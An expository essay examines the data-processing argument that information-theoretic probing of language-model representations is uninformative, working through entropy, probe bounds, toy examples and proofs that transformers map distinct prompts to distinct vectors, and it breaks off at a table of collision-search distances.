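# The data-processing argument against probing neural networks for information

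## What does a probe measure?

A probe is a supervised model trained to predict some property of a text, such as the part of speech of a word, from the vectors that a neural network computes while processing the text. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents, and they commonly interpret a probe's results as a measure of how much information about the property the vectors contain. The data-processing argument is an objection to this interpretation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that no probe is needed to measure this information, because a theorem implies that if the network gives different sentences different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

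### From text to vectors

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each token up in a table that assigns a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to every entry in the vocabulary. At this stage "love" has the same vector wherever it occurs. The network then revises the vectors layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two terms to the vector at each position. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

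$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which forms a weighted mixture of the vectors at several positions and so brings context into the vector at position $i$. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The vector at one position of one layer is a *token vector*; all the token vectors of a layer taken together are the *whole-layer state*.

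How much context reaches a token vector depends on the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) mainly covers GPT-like models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. BERT, a 2018 model that much of the probing literature studies, uses context on both sides of a word. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour". A GPT-like model computes the same vector for "love" in both sentences, because nothing precedes it, so no probe on that vector alone could tell the noun from the verb. In BERT, the rest of the sentence can make the two vectors differ.

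### How a researcher trains a probe

Pimentel and colleagues introduce the task with "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Blind" is an adjective in the first sentence and a verb in the second, while "love" is a noun in both and only changes from subject to object. So the word type (the word without its context) does not determine the tag of "blind", but a token vector can if it encodes enough of the sentence.

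To check whether it has, a researcher takes a corpus in which linguists have tagged every word by hand. The Penn Treebank, a standard choice for English, uses 45 tags. The researcher runs the sentences through the network without changing its weights and stores each word's vector from one layer next to its tag. These pairs are the training data for the probe. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant for each tag, and converts the results into probabilities over the tags. Training adjusts the matrix and constants so that the correct tags get high probability. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, does the same with one or more layers of nonlinear units in between. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences not used in training.

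Probes predict part of speech accurately. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, reached an accuracy of 97.2% with a linear probe and 97.3% with an MLP on vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. Much of this accuracy comes from the word type alone. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a linear probe on vectors from GloVe, which assigns each word type one fixed vector. The probe predicted 90.5% of the Penn Treebank tags correctly, compared with just under 97% for a linear probe on the best layer of the smaller BERT model.

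It is less clear what a figure like 97% measures. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, collects the terms that researchers have applied to good probe scores (quality, readability, extractability, usability) and observes that they often go undefined. Later papers still interpret probing in different ways. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats probe accuracy as a proxy for how accessible information is, while *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) describes training a probe as estimating mutual information. Accessibility and mutual information are different quantities, and only mutual information already has an exact definition.

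### Entropy and mutual information

Write $T$ for the property, here the tag, and $R$ for the representation, here a token vector. The *entropy* of $T$ is the average uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the vector:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. The 16 tags in the English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used have about 3.61 bits, because nouns are far more common than interjections.

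The *conditional entropy* $H(T\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. For each value $r$ of the vector, one computes the entropy of the tag among words with that vector, and then averages over vectors according to how often they occur. *Mutual information* is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose "blind" is a verb in half of its occurrences and an adjective in the other half, so that $H(T)$ is 1 bit. Let $R$ record only the preceding word. A quarter of the occurrences follow "can" and are all verbs; a quarter follow "is" and are all adjectives; the remaining half follow other words and split evenly between verb and adjective. For half of the occurrences, then, no uncertainty remains, and for the other half a full bit does:

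$$H(T\mid R) = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 0.5, \qquad I(T;R) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

A vector's mutual information with $T$ cannot exceed $H(T)$, since the vector cannot remove more uncertainty about $T$ than there was. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of the savannah, which holds at most one bit about whether a lion is present, however many pixels it has.

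All these formulas use the true probabilities $p$, which are given in the toy case. For real sentences and vectors, nobody knows these probabilities, so the probe has to estimate them.

### Why a probe gives a lower bound

A probe supplies its own probabilities, $q(t\mid r)$, for each tag given the vector. Its *cross-entropy* is the average surprise of its predictions, where the surprise at a correct tag to which it gave probability $q$ is $-\log_2 q$:

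$$H_q(T\mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(t\mid r)\right].$$

The average runs over pairs of tags and vectors as they actually occur. This is also the quantity that training usually minimises. To connect it with the true conditional entropy, split the logarithm of the true probability in two:

$$\log_2 p(t\mid r) = \log_2 q(t\mid r) + \log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}.$$

Averaging both sides and changing the sign gives

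$$H(T\mid R) = H_q(T\mid R) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid r)\big)\right].$$

The last term is an average of *Kullback–Leibler divergences*. For a given vector the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t\mid r)\log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)},$$

the extra surprise that comes from predicting with $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. (This follows from the concavity of the logarithm: the average of $\log_2(q/p)$ under $p$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, and that average is at most 1.) So a probe's cross-entropy is never below the true conditional entropy, and subtracting it from $H(T)$ can only understate the mutual information:

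$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

In the "blind" example, suppose a probe gives the correct tag a probability of 3/4 after "can" and "is", and splits its probability evenly elsewhere. Its cross-entropy is about 0.71 bits, so the bound is 0.29 bits, while the true value is 0.5. The 0.21-bit gap is the expected divergence. An overconfident probe might give the correct tag a probability of 1 after "can" and "is", but put 90% on "verb" everywhere else. Its cross-entropy is about 0.87 bits, so its bound is only 0.13. If each probe picks the tag with the higher probability and breaks ties at random, both are right three times in four. Probes with the same accuracy can therefore have different cross-entropies, and the bound depends on cross-entropy, not accuracy. If the overconfident probe put 99% on "verb" in the unclear cases, its bound would fall to about −0.66 bits, a valid but useless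 lower bound on 0.5.

For BERT's vectors and English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Subtracting this from the entropy of 3.61 bits leaves at least 3.38 bits of information, or about 94% of the initial uncertainty. For Marathi they measured 0.76 bits against an entropy of 3.17, which gives a bound of 2.41 bits, or 76%. Cross-entropy is the sum of the uncertainty that remains given the vectors and the divergence, which is due to the probe's shortcomings, and the score alone does not separate them. The higher Marathi score may well be due to divergence, since the English probe had about 204,000 training words and the Marathi probe about 3,000. The smaller bound is therefore not good evidence that BERT's vectors contain less about Marathi grammar. The estimates also have sampling error, because the inequality holds for the average over the true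 distribution and the Marathi test set had just 412 words.

### The case for the best probe

If probing means estimating $I(T;R)$, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on unseen data. $H(T)$ does not depend on the probe, so that probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better" and concluded that researchers should always prefer the probe that performs best, however complex it is.

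This ran against the custom of using simple probes, which is as old as the word "probe" in this use. Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers to measure how far each layer had made the classes linearly separable. Others worried that a powerful probe would compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained recurrent networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions spelled out in words, such as "five minus two", with nested brackets. They asked whether the best network kept a running total or worked out each bracket separately, and trained probes to predict the intermediate results of each strategy from the network's state. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket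 results. They used a linear probe, which could only read results out, because a probe that could do the arithmetic would have made the comparison weak evidence about the network's own strategy.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang described it as well known that probes should not be too complex, but they also found that MLPs were at least as popular as linear probes in practice. The usual defence of MLPs was that a network might encode a property nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or just that the probe has learned the task. To help tell these apart, they devised control tasks, which assign random labels to word types so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), a well-known 2019 method for recovering parse trees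 was linear so that the probe would not learn to parse. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) still justify their linear probes in the same way in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

Pimentel and colleagues rejected Hewitt and Liang's question as a false dichotomy. Suppose a probe has learned from its training data that "blind" after "can" is a verb. Asking whether that rule belongs to the probe or to the representation is meaningless for mutual information. $I(T;R)$ already includes everything that someone who knew the true distribution could predict from the vector, and that person would know the rule about "can" without any training. Learning the rule only brings the probe's distribution $q$ closer to the true distribution $p$. It doesn't add the preceding word to the vector, and the rule helps on a new sentence only if the vector already reflects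 that word.

The same experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions. When Liu and colleagues replaced a linear probe with an MLP on ELMo's vectors, the score for detecting grammatical errors rose from 29.4 to 47.5. A defender of simple probes would suspect that the MLP gained the extra 18 points by learning the task itself. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the linear probe failed to extract much of the information in the vectors.

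A bigger probe does not always give a better bound, because with few training examples it may well do worse on unseen text than a small one. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 models of varying depth and width, selected the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and used its cross-entropy on a separate test set as the estimate. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) adopts the same criterion.

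The derivation seems hard to fault, but one can dispute the premise that probing aims to measure mutual information. Liu and colleagues, for example, limited themselves to a linear probe because they wanted to know what a model could *easily* extract. Better probes raise the bound towards $I(T;R)$, which cannot exceed $H(T)$. For BERT and English parts of speech, the measured figures place $I(T;R)$ between 3.38 and 3.61 bits. Even if we accept the premise, training ever better probes to narrow that gap makes sense only if nobody can work out the true value beforehand.

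## Why would every layer hold the same information as the input?

The theorem that Pimentel and colleagues use to settle the true value of $I(T;R)$ beforehand implies only that a text and the network's representation of it carry the same amount of information about the tags, provided that different texts get different representations. It does not give that amount in bits, which depends on the language and the tags.

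In a very small language we can compute all of these quantities exactly. Suppose that it has only four sentences, all equally likely, and that $T$ is the part of speech of the first word:

- "love is blind" (noun)
- "love your neighbour" (verb)
- "dogs bark" (noun)
- "dogs sleep" (noun)

Three cases in four are nouns, so

$$H(T) = -\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}.$$

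The sentence $S$ determines the tag, so $I(T;S)$ is also 0.811 bits. The word type $W$ determines the tag only for "dogs". For "love", which makes up half of the cases, one bit of uncertainty remains, so $H(T\mid W)$ is 0.5 bits and $I(T;W)$ is 0.311 bits.

### The data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality applies to three variables in a chain, $T \to S \to R$, where $R$ depends on $T$ only through $S$. (Such a chain is called a Markov chain.) Probing fits this description. The network computes $R$ from the sentence with fixed weights, and it has no access to the tag that a linguist assigned, so once we know the sentence, $R$ has no further connection to $T$. For any such chain,

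$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Processing cannot create information, as TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* puts it.

The proof uses *conditional* mutual information. $I(T;R\mid S)$ is the fall in uncertainty about $T$ from learning $R$ when one already knows $S$. Like ordinary mutual information, it is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences and cannot be negative. The chain rule states that the information in two variables together equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. One can take the two variables in either order:

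$$I(T;S,R) = I(T;S) + I(T;R\mid S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S\mid R).$$

Lecture notes from UMass prove the theorem from this line. Since $S$ fixes $R$, someone who knows the sentence learns nothing more from the representation, and $I(T;R\mid S)$ is zero. What remains is

$$I(T;S) - I(T;R) = I(T;S\mid R).$$

The right-hand side is never negative, which proves the inequality. The equation also gives the exact size of the loss, which is how much someone who has the representation could still learn about the tag by going back to the sentence. Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, introduced the name "relevant information loss" for this kind of loss, which concerns a chosen target rather than the whole input. The loss about the whole input is $H(S\mid R)$, the uncertainty that remains about which sentence produced the representation.

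The two losses can differ a lot. In the table, a "network" assigns a number to each of the four sentences, in the order they appear above.

| Codes | What the codes merge | $H(S\mid R)$ | $I(T;R)$ | Loss about $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | nothing | 0 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 40, −7.2, 0.001, 3 | nothing | 0 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | the two "dogs" sentences | 0.5 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | the two "love" sentences | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
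| 1, 2, 1, 1 | all the nouns | 1.19 | 0.811 | 0 |

Any four distinct codes keep the full 0.811 bits about the tag, whatever the numbers are. Merging the "dogs" sentences loses half a bit about the sentence but nothing about the tag, because both are nouns. Merging the "love" sentences also loses half a bit, all of it about the tag. In the last row, the code is effectively the tag itself, so it discards 1.19 of the sentence's 2 bits but loses nothing about $T$. Statisticians call such a code a sufficient statistic for $T$, and TU Berlin gives this as the exact condition for equality in the theorem.

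So distinct codes aren't needed to keep the information about one property, but they do keep the information about every property at once. The code that merges the "dogs" sentences keeps all the information about parts of speech but loses the information about whether the dogs bark or sleep.

### Applying it to BERT

Pimentel and colleagues begin with determinism. With its weights fixed, BERT always computes the same vectors for the same sentence, so adding these vectors to the joint distribution of tags and sentences adds no randomness. (A sentence has one tag per word, so $S$ strictly stands for the sentence together with the position of the word in question. In the toy language the position is always the first.)

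BERT's knowledge of English from its training text doesn't add information either, because mutual information is calculated as if the true distribution were already fully known. Pimentel and Cotterell, who both helped make the original argument, write in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) that seeing more data adds no information under the true distribution. They list this among the properties of information theory that conflict with experience in machine learning.

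The argument depends on Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that no token vector occurs twice unless it comes from the same position in the same sentence. They call this assumption mild and argue that a coincidence would be infinitesimally unlikely, because a finite vocabulary yields only countably many sentences, while the space of real vectors is uncountable. They add that even if every vector were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the probability of drawing the same one twice would be zero. They set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

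This defence is incomplete because counting shows only that every sentence could have its own vector, not that a given function assigns it one. For example, averaging the context-free vectors of a sentence's words maps into the same uncountable space, but it gives "greed can blind love" and "love can blind greed" the same vector because they contain the same words. The Gaussian comparison has a similar gap, since a network does not draw its vectors independently. The defence therefore has to show that a particular architecture gives different sentences different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) offer a proof for GPT-like models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*.

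If uniqueness does hold, every whole-layer state that BERT can produce belongs to exactly one sentence. An inverse function from states to sentences then exists. Nobody has to be able to compute it, and an infinitely long lookup table would count. Write $R = \mathrm{BERT}(S)$ for the whole-layer state and apply the data-processing inequality twice:

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) \;=\; I(T;S).$$

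The first inequality holds because BERT processes the sentence, and the second because the inverse processes BERT's output. The inverse returns the original sentence, so the line begins and ends with the same quantity, and everything in between must equal it. Hence $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$. The loss formula gives the same result. If $R$ determines $S$, the sentence adds no information about $T$ once $R$ is known, so $I(T;S\mid R)$ is zero.

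The same argument applies beyond BERT and language. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same two inequalities to prove that one-to-one functions preserve mutual information in general. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues drew a new conclusion from this about probing. They wrote that if probing means estimating mutual information, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical", because we know the answer a priori.

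### From one layer to the next

The theorem also applies inside the network. In a transformer, each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before and from nothing else. The whole-layer states $R_0$ (the embedding layer), $R_1$ and so on up to the last layer $R_L$ therefore form a chain, and

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R_0) \ge I(T;R_1) \ge \dots \ge I(T;R_L).$$

If the final layer's state still determines the sentence, every layer holds the same information as the input. The embedding layer, which only looks up the words and marks their positions, therefore has as much information about syntax as the final layer.

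If some layer does lose information, no later layer can restore it. Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, proved that losses about the input add up along a sequence of functions:

$$H(S\mid R_2) = H(S\mid R_1) + H(R_1\mid R_2).$$

Neither term on the right can be negative. If layer 3 gave the two "love" sentences the same state, layer 4 would receive identical input for both and compute identical output, as would every later layer.

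Research on a different question met the same problem. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews a theory that a network first learns to fit its labels during training and then compresses its input, discarding information not needed to predict the labels. The main evidence was an experiment with a small classifier whose layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The experimenters plotted each layer's information about the input and the label during training, and the information about the input rose and then slowly fell.

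The true mutual information could not have changed like this. The experimenters treated the input as one of $n$ equally likely examples, and the activation function was one-to-one. For almost all weights, such a network keeps the $n$ examples distinct, even in the layer with 2 units. The information about the input is then $\log n$ throughout training, and the information about the label is also constant. The curves changed because the experimenters sorted each unit's activation into 30 bins before computing the mutual information, and binning merges nearby values. The data-processing inequality no longer holds for binned values. The review calls mutual information "vacuous" in deterministic networks of this kind, and describes estimating a quantity whose true value we already know as an unwarranted way to study learning.

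### One vector or the whole layer?

The claim that every layer holds the same information as the input seems to conflict with ordinary probing results. Liu and colleagues found that linear probes did much better on BERT's best layer than on context-free word vectors. Part of the explanation is that their probes took one token vector at a time, while the chain of inequalities applies to the state of the whole layer.

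Pimentel and colleagues are not entirely clear about this difference. They define $R$ as the vector of a single token, but state their theorem for the sequence of all token vectors in the sentence. Under their uniqueness assumption the choice doesn't matter, because a token vector that never recurs identifies its sentence. They use this later in the paper to map a single vector back to the sentence. Assuming that whole-layer states are unique would be enough for the theorem. The stronger assumption about token vectors fails at the embedding layer of every transformer, and in many current models it fails at every layer.

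At the embedding layer, a token vector depends only on the word and its position. For example, *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) writes it as the sum of a word-type vector and a position vector. In the toy language, the first vector therefore has 0.311 bits of information about the tag, as much as the word type does. The whole embedding layer has 0.811 bits because it also includes the vectors for "is" and "your".

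Once BERT's first attention layer has brought in the context, the first vector's information about the tag can rise from 0.311 to 0.811 bits. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the new vector is a function of all the vectors in the embedding layer, not just the one at the same position, so it can hold up to the 0.811 bits of the whole layer. Information about a word's tag may therefore rise with depth at one position while the layer's total stays constant or falls.

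If BERT's token vectors are unique from the first attention layer onwards, the true information at one position rises in a single step, from what the word and its position provide to what the whole sentence provides. It then stays at that level through the remaining layers, so a gradual improvement from layer to layer would need a different explanation.

GPT-like models never take this step for the first word. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct a prompt from a model's vectors, points out that the vector at position $t$ in these models depends only on the tokens up to $t$. The first vector's information about the tag therefore stays at 0.311 bits in every layer, and neither training nor a better probe can change that.

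*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) treats this as a defect of the vectors such models produce, and proposes feeding in the text twice and taking the vectors from the second copy. In "love is blind love is blind", the second "love" comes after the first "is blind", so its vector can differ from that of the second "love" in "love your neighbour love your neighbour". Repeating the text raises the limit from 0.311 to 0.811 bits without changing the model's weights.

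At later positions the limit is less severe. By the second word of the toy sentences, a left-to-right model has read enough to tell all four apart, so the vector there can have the full 0.811 bits about the tag of the *first* word. More generally, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns the vector at the last position of a prompt, which almost surely differs between any two different prompts. The words up to position $i$ are themselves a prompt, and position $i$ is its last. So in a model that meets their conditions,

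$$I(T;R_i) = I(T;S_{\le i}),$$

where $R_i$ is the final-layer vector at position $i$ and $S_{\le i}$ is the text up to and including it. The shortfall from $I(T;S)$ is the information that the later words would have added. It depends on the language and on the position of the word, and it's the same for every model that meets the conditions.

Several papers have estimated how much information a single token's vector contains, and the estimates vary with depth. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) ran 262,144 text samples through Llama 3.2-1B and estimated the entropy of the vectors at fixed positions. In a deterministic network, the entropy of a vector equals its mutual information with the text. Deeper layers had higher entropy, which the paper attributes to the context that each layer brings in. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations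 in the Transformer* (2019) estimated the mutual information between a token's vector and the token's identity. The estimate fell from layer to layer in a left-to-right language model, but in a model trained to fill in masked words, as BERT is, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers.

The data-processing inequality permits both rises and falls at a single position, but neither is possible if different contexts always lead to different vectors. Every vector then determines its own token, so the true information about the token's identity is the same at all layers. The fall would have to come from the method of estimation, as would any increase in entropy after the first layer in which the vectors are unique. On that assumption, the curves describe how the vectors are arranged, such as how far apart they lie, rather than how much Shannon information they contain.

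### What the quantity cannot show

The proof makes no reference to training. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a GPT-like model keeps its prompts distinct from random initialisation onwards, and that training preserves this. If so, the whole-layer state has 0.811 bits of mutual information with the tag in the toy language both before and after training, and even a perfect measurement would show no difference.

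Encryption is an even more extreme case. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans even if nobody can decipher them. If the four toy sentences are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, encrypting them with the fixed key 10 flips the first digit and produces 10, 11, 00 and 01. The four codes are still distinct, so they keep all 0.811 bits.

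This works only if the key stays the same. If the sender chose a new random key for each message, every sentence would be equally likely to become any of the four codes, and the encrypted text would have no information about the tag. This is the one-time pad. *Cryptographic Nature* (2015) describes Shannon's requirement that it have zero mutual information between message and cryptogram. With random keys, the encrypted text is no longer a function of the sentence alone, and no inverse from code to sentence exists. With a fixed key, the inverse exists. Mutual information is calculated from the true distribution of codes and tags, and knowing that distribution is as good as having the key.

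So if the representations are injective, $I(T;R)$ is the same for every layer of every network, trained or untrained, and can't be used to rank them. It can still be informative about language. In the toy example, $I(T;S) - I(T;W)$ is half a bit, which is how much information about $T$ the rest of the sentence adds to the word type. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

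The argument also applies outside text. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studies MDM, a model that generates movement by removing noise step by step and estimates the final motion along the way. A linear probe on MDM's last layer predicted the balance of the final motion better than a calculation from this estimate did. According to the paper, Shannon information cannot separate the two representations, and they differ in how much of the information a given readout can use. The paper therefore rejects the inference that the layer contains knowledge of physics that the estimate lacks.

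One can take the result as a refutation of probing or as a sign that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. Pimentel and Cotterell lean towards the second view. They write that the 2020 analysis described only the limiting case of unlimited data and computation, in which a pre-trained network would be pointless because one could predict the tags equally well from the raw text. In practice, BERT's vectors are much more useful than the raw text to the models people train on them. The second view seems better, because the theorem gives the same value to BERT's vectors and to an encrypted copy of the text, and anyone who probes a network wants a measure that distinguishes the two.

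### How much would collisions cost?

Someone who wants to keep mutual information as the measure could instead reject the premise that every sentence has its own representation. If networks do merge sentences, then $I(T;R)$ can fall below $I(T;S)$ and might differ between networks after all. How much room this leaves depends on the loss formula. Expanding it gives

$$I(T;S\mid R) = H(S\mid R) - H(S\mid R,T) \le H(S\mid R),$$

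so the loss about any property is at most the remaining uncertainty about the sentence. Merging the "love" sentences reaches this limit, with 0.5 bits on both sides. Merging the "dogs" sentences leaves the same 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the sentence but loses nothing about the tag.

It is hard to calculate $H(S\mid R)$ for a real network, but one can try to reconstruct the text from the representation and count the failures. *Fano's inequality* converts the error rate into a bound. If the best guess is wrong with probability $P_e$, and there are $M$ possible sentences, then

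$$H(S\mid R) \le h_b(P_e) + P_e\log_2(M-1),$$

where $h_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $P_e$. Take texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes $\log_2 M$ about 312. An error rate of one in a thousand then limits the loss to about 0.32 bits. This is a loose bound, as TU Berlin warns it can be when there are many possibilities. It allows for the chance that, whenever the guess is wrong, any other sentence is equally likely to be the right one.

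For a property with few values, a direct argument gives a much tighter bound. If only one sentence produces a certain state, that state loses nothing. If several sentences share a state, the uncertainty about the tag can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tags. So if $c$ is the probability that a sentence shares its state with another, and there are $K$ tags,

$$I(T;S) - I(T;R) \le c\,\log_2 K.$$

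With the 16 English tags, $\log_2 K$ is 4. If one sentence in a thousand shared its state with another, the loss would be at most 0.004 bits, out of an entropy of 3.61 bits. To lose even half a bit, a network would have to give at least one sentence in eight, weighted by frequency, the same state as a sentence with a different tag. Rare collisions between whole-layer states would therefore not make mutual information a useful way to compare networks.

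## Do real language models keep every input distinct?

The counting argument that Pimentel and colleagues gave for unique vectors doesn't rule out that training might push the weights towards exactly those values at which different texts get the same final vector. A language model learns to predict the next token, and this doesn't require keeping texts distinct. "Paris" is a likely next word after both "The capital of France is" and "France has as its capital", so a network that gave them the same final vector would predict about as well as one that did not.

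For left-to-right transformers that compute with exact real numbers, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this has probability zero.

### A proof for left-to-right models

One usually fixes the weights of a network and varies the text. The proof fixes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and varies the weights $\theta$. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer vector at the last position of $s$, and define

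$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The two prompts collide at exactly those weights where $h$ is zero, so the task is to determine how large that set is.

The answer depends on $h$ being *real-analytic*, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and sums, products, compositions and quotients preserve it as long as no denominator is zero. A transformer is composed of such operations: matrix products, the exponentials in attention, a normalisation step that divides by a quantity kept above zero, and a smooth activation function. An analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero (a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane).

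Two common activation functions show why analyticity matters. ReLU, which returns $\max(0,w)$, is not analytic and is zero for every $w \le 0$. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies $w$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $w$. It is analytic and is zero only at $w=0$.

A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, and Nikolaou and colleagues build one by hand. They set all the weights inside the layers to zero if the prompts differ in length or in their last token. Each layer then adds nothing, so the final vector is the embedding of the last token plus a vector for its position, and these can be chosen so that the sum differs between the two prompts. They use one attention head if the prompts have the same length and last token but differ earlier, like "greed can blind love" and "fear can blind love".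 The last position attends almost entirely to the first token that differs, and the head copies over a mark that "greed" has and "fear" lacks.

So for any two different prompts, the weights that make them collide have measure zero. A finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero. If the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian or any other distribution with a density, the probability that any two prompts collide is therefore zero. The 2020 paper's comparison with random draws is sound when applied to the initial weights instead of the vectors, because only the weights are actually drawn at random.

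Training could still undo this. A step of gradient descent replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Such a step can map a region of weights with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. For example, with a single weight and $L=\theta^2/2$, one step with $\eta=1$ sends every starting value to zero. With $\eta=1/2$, each step only halves the weight, so a spread-out distribution stays spread out.

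The determinant of a training step's Jacobian matrix is the factor by which the step stretches or shrinks small volumes of weight space. For a transformer, this determinant is an analytic function of the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is non-zero for at least one choice of weights when the step size is between 0 and 1, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step is locally invertible and can't flatten a volume. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps, whichever examples the training batches contain, and the probability of a collision stays at zero.

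### Conditions and exceptions

Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. It requires a vector width of at least 4, at least one attention head per layer, and a limit on prompt length. It also requires analytic activation functions, which all 18 models in the paper's survey have, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The condition on training is harder to meet. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step using that weight's past gradients. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to any update rule that does not squash regions in this way, and argues that Adam typically qualifies. It also extends the result from the final layer to the earlier ones. The proof does not cover training in low precision or with hard limits on the size of weights or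 gradients. Strictly speaking, it covers no real training run, because computers can store only finitely many weight values, and a set of exceptions with measure zero could include all of them.

Whether a model keeps inputs distinct also depends on how it encodes position. The hand-built weights separate prompts of different lengths by giving each position its own vector, as GPT-2 does. Llama and many other current models instead use *rotary* encodings, which affect only the attention weights between positions. If a prompt repeats a single token, as in "no no no", all positions start with the same vector, and an average of identical vectors is that same vector, however the average is weighted. All positions therefore still agree after every later layer, and the last vector is the same for one "no", two or three, whatever the network's weights. Llama's tokenizer breaks this symmetry by adding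 a start-of-text token to the front of every prompt. Without such a token, these models give some different prompts the same last vector, though only rather odd ones. The whole-layer state still differs, because it contains one vector per token.

The theorem doesn't formally cover BERT, the model for which Pimentel and colleagues made their argument, because BERT is not left-to-right. Part of the proof carries over, since Nikolaou and colleagues show that attention in both directions is also analytic. To complete it, someone would have to find separating weights for every pair of token positions in every pair of sentences, and redo the part of the proof about training for BERT's objective. The single attention head that distinguishes "greed" from "fear" seems like it would also work in BERT, which has GELU activations and learned position vectors. I expect the theorem to extend to BERT, but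 this is a conjecture.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't establish how far apart the vectors are. Two vectors that differ only in the 100th decimal place count as distinct, though a computer would not normally store enough digits to tell them apart. The distances between vectors in real models have to be measured.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text, and Python code. In each model they compared the last-position vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any layer. The table gives the distance between the closest two vectors.

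| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
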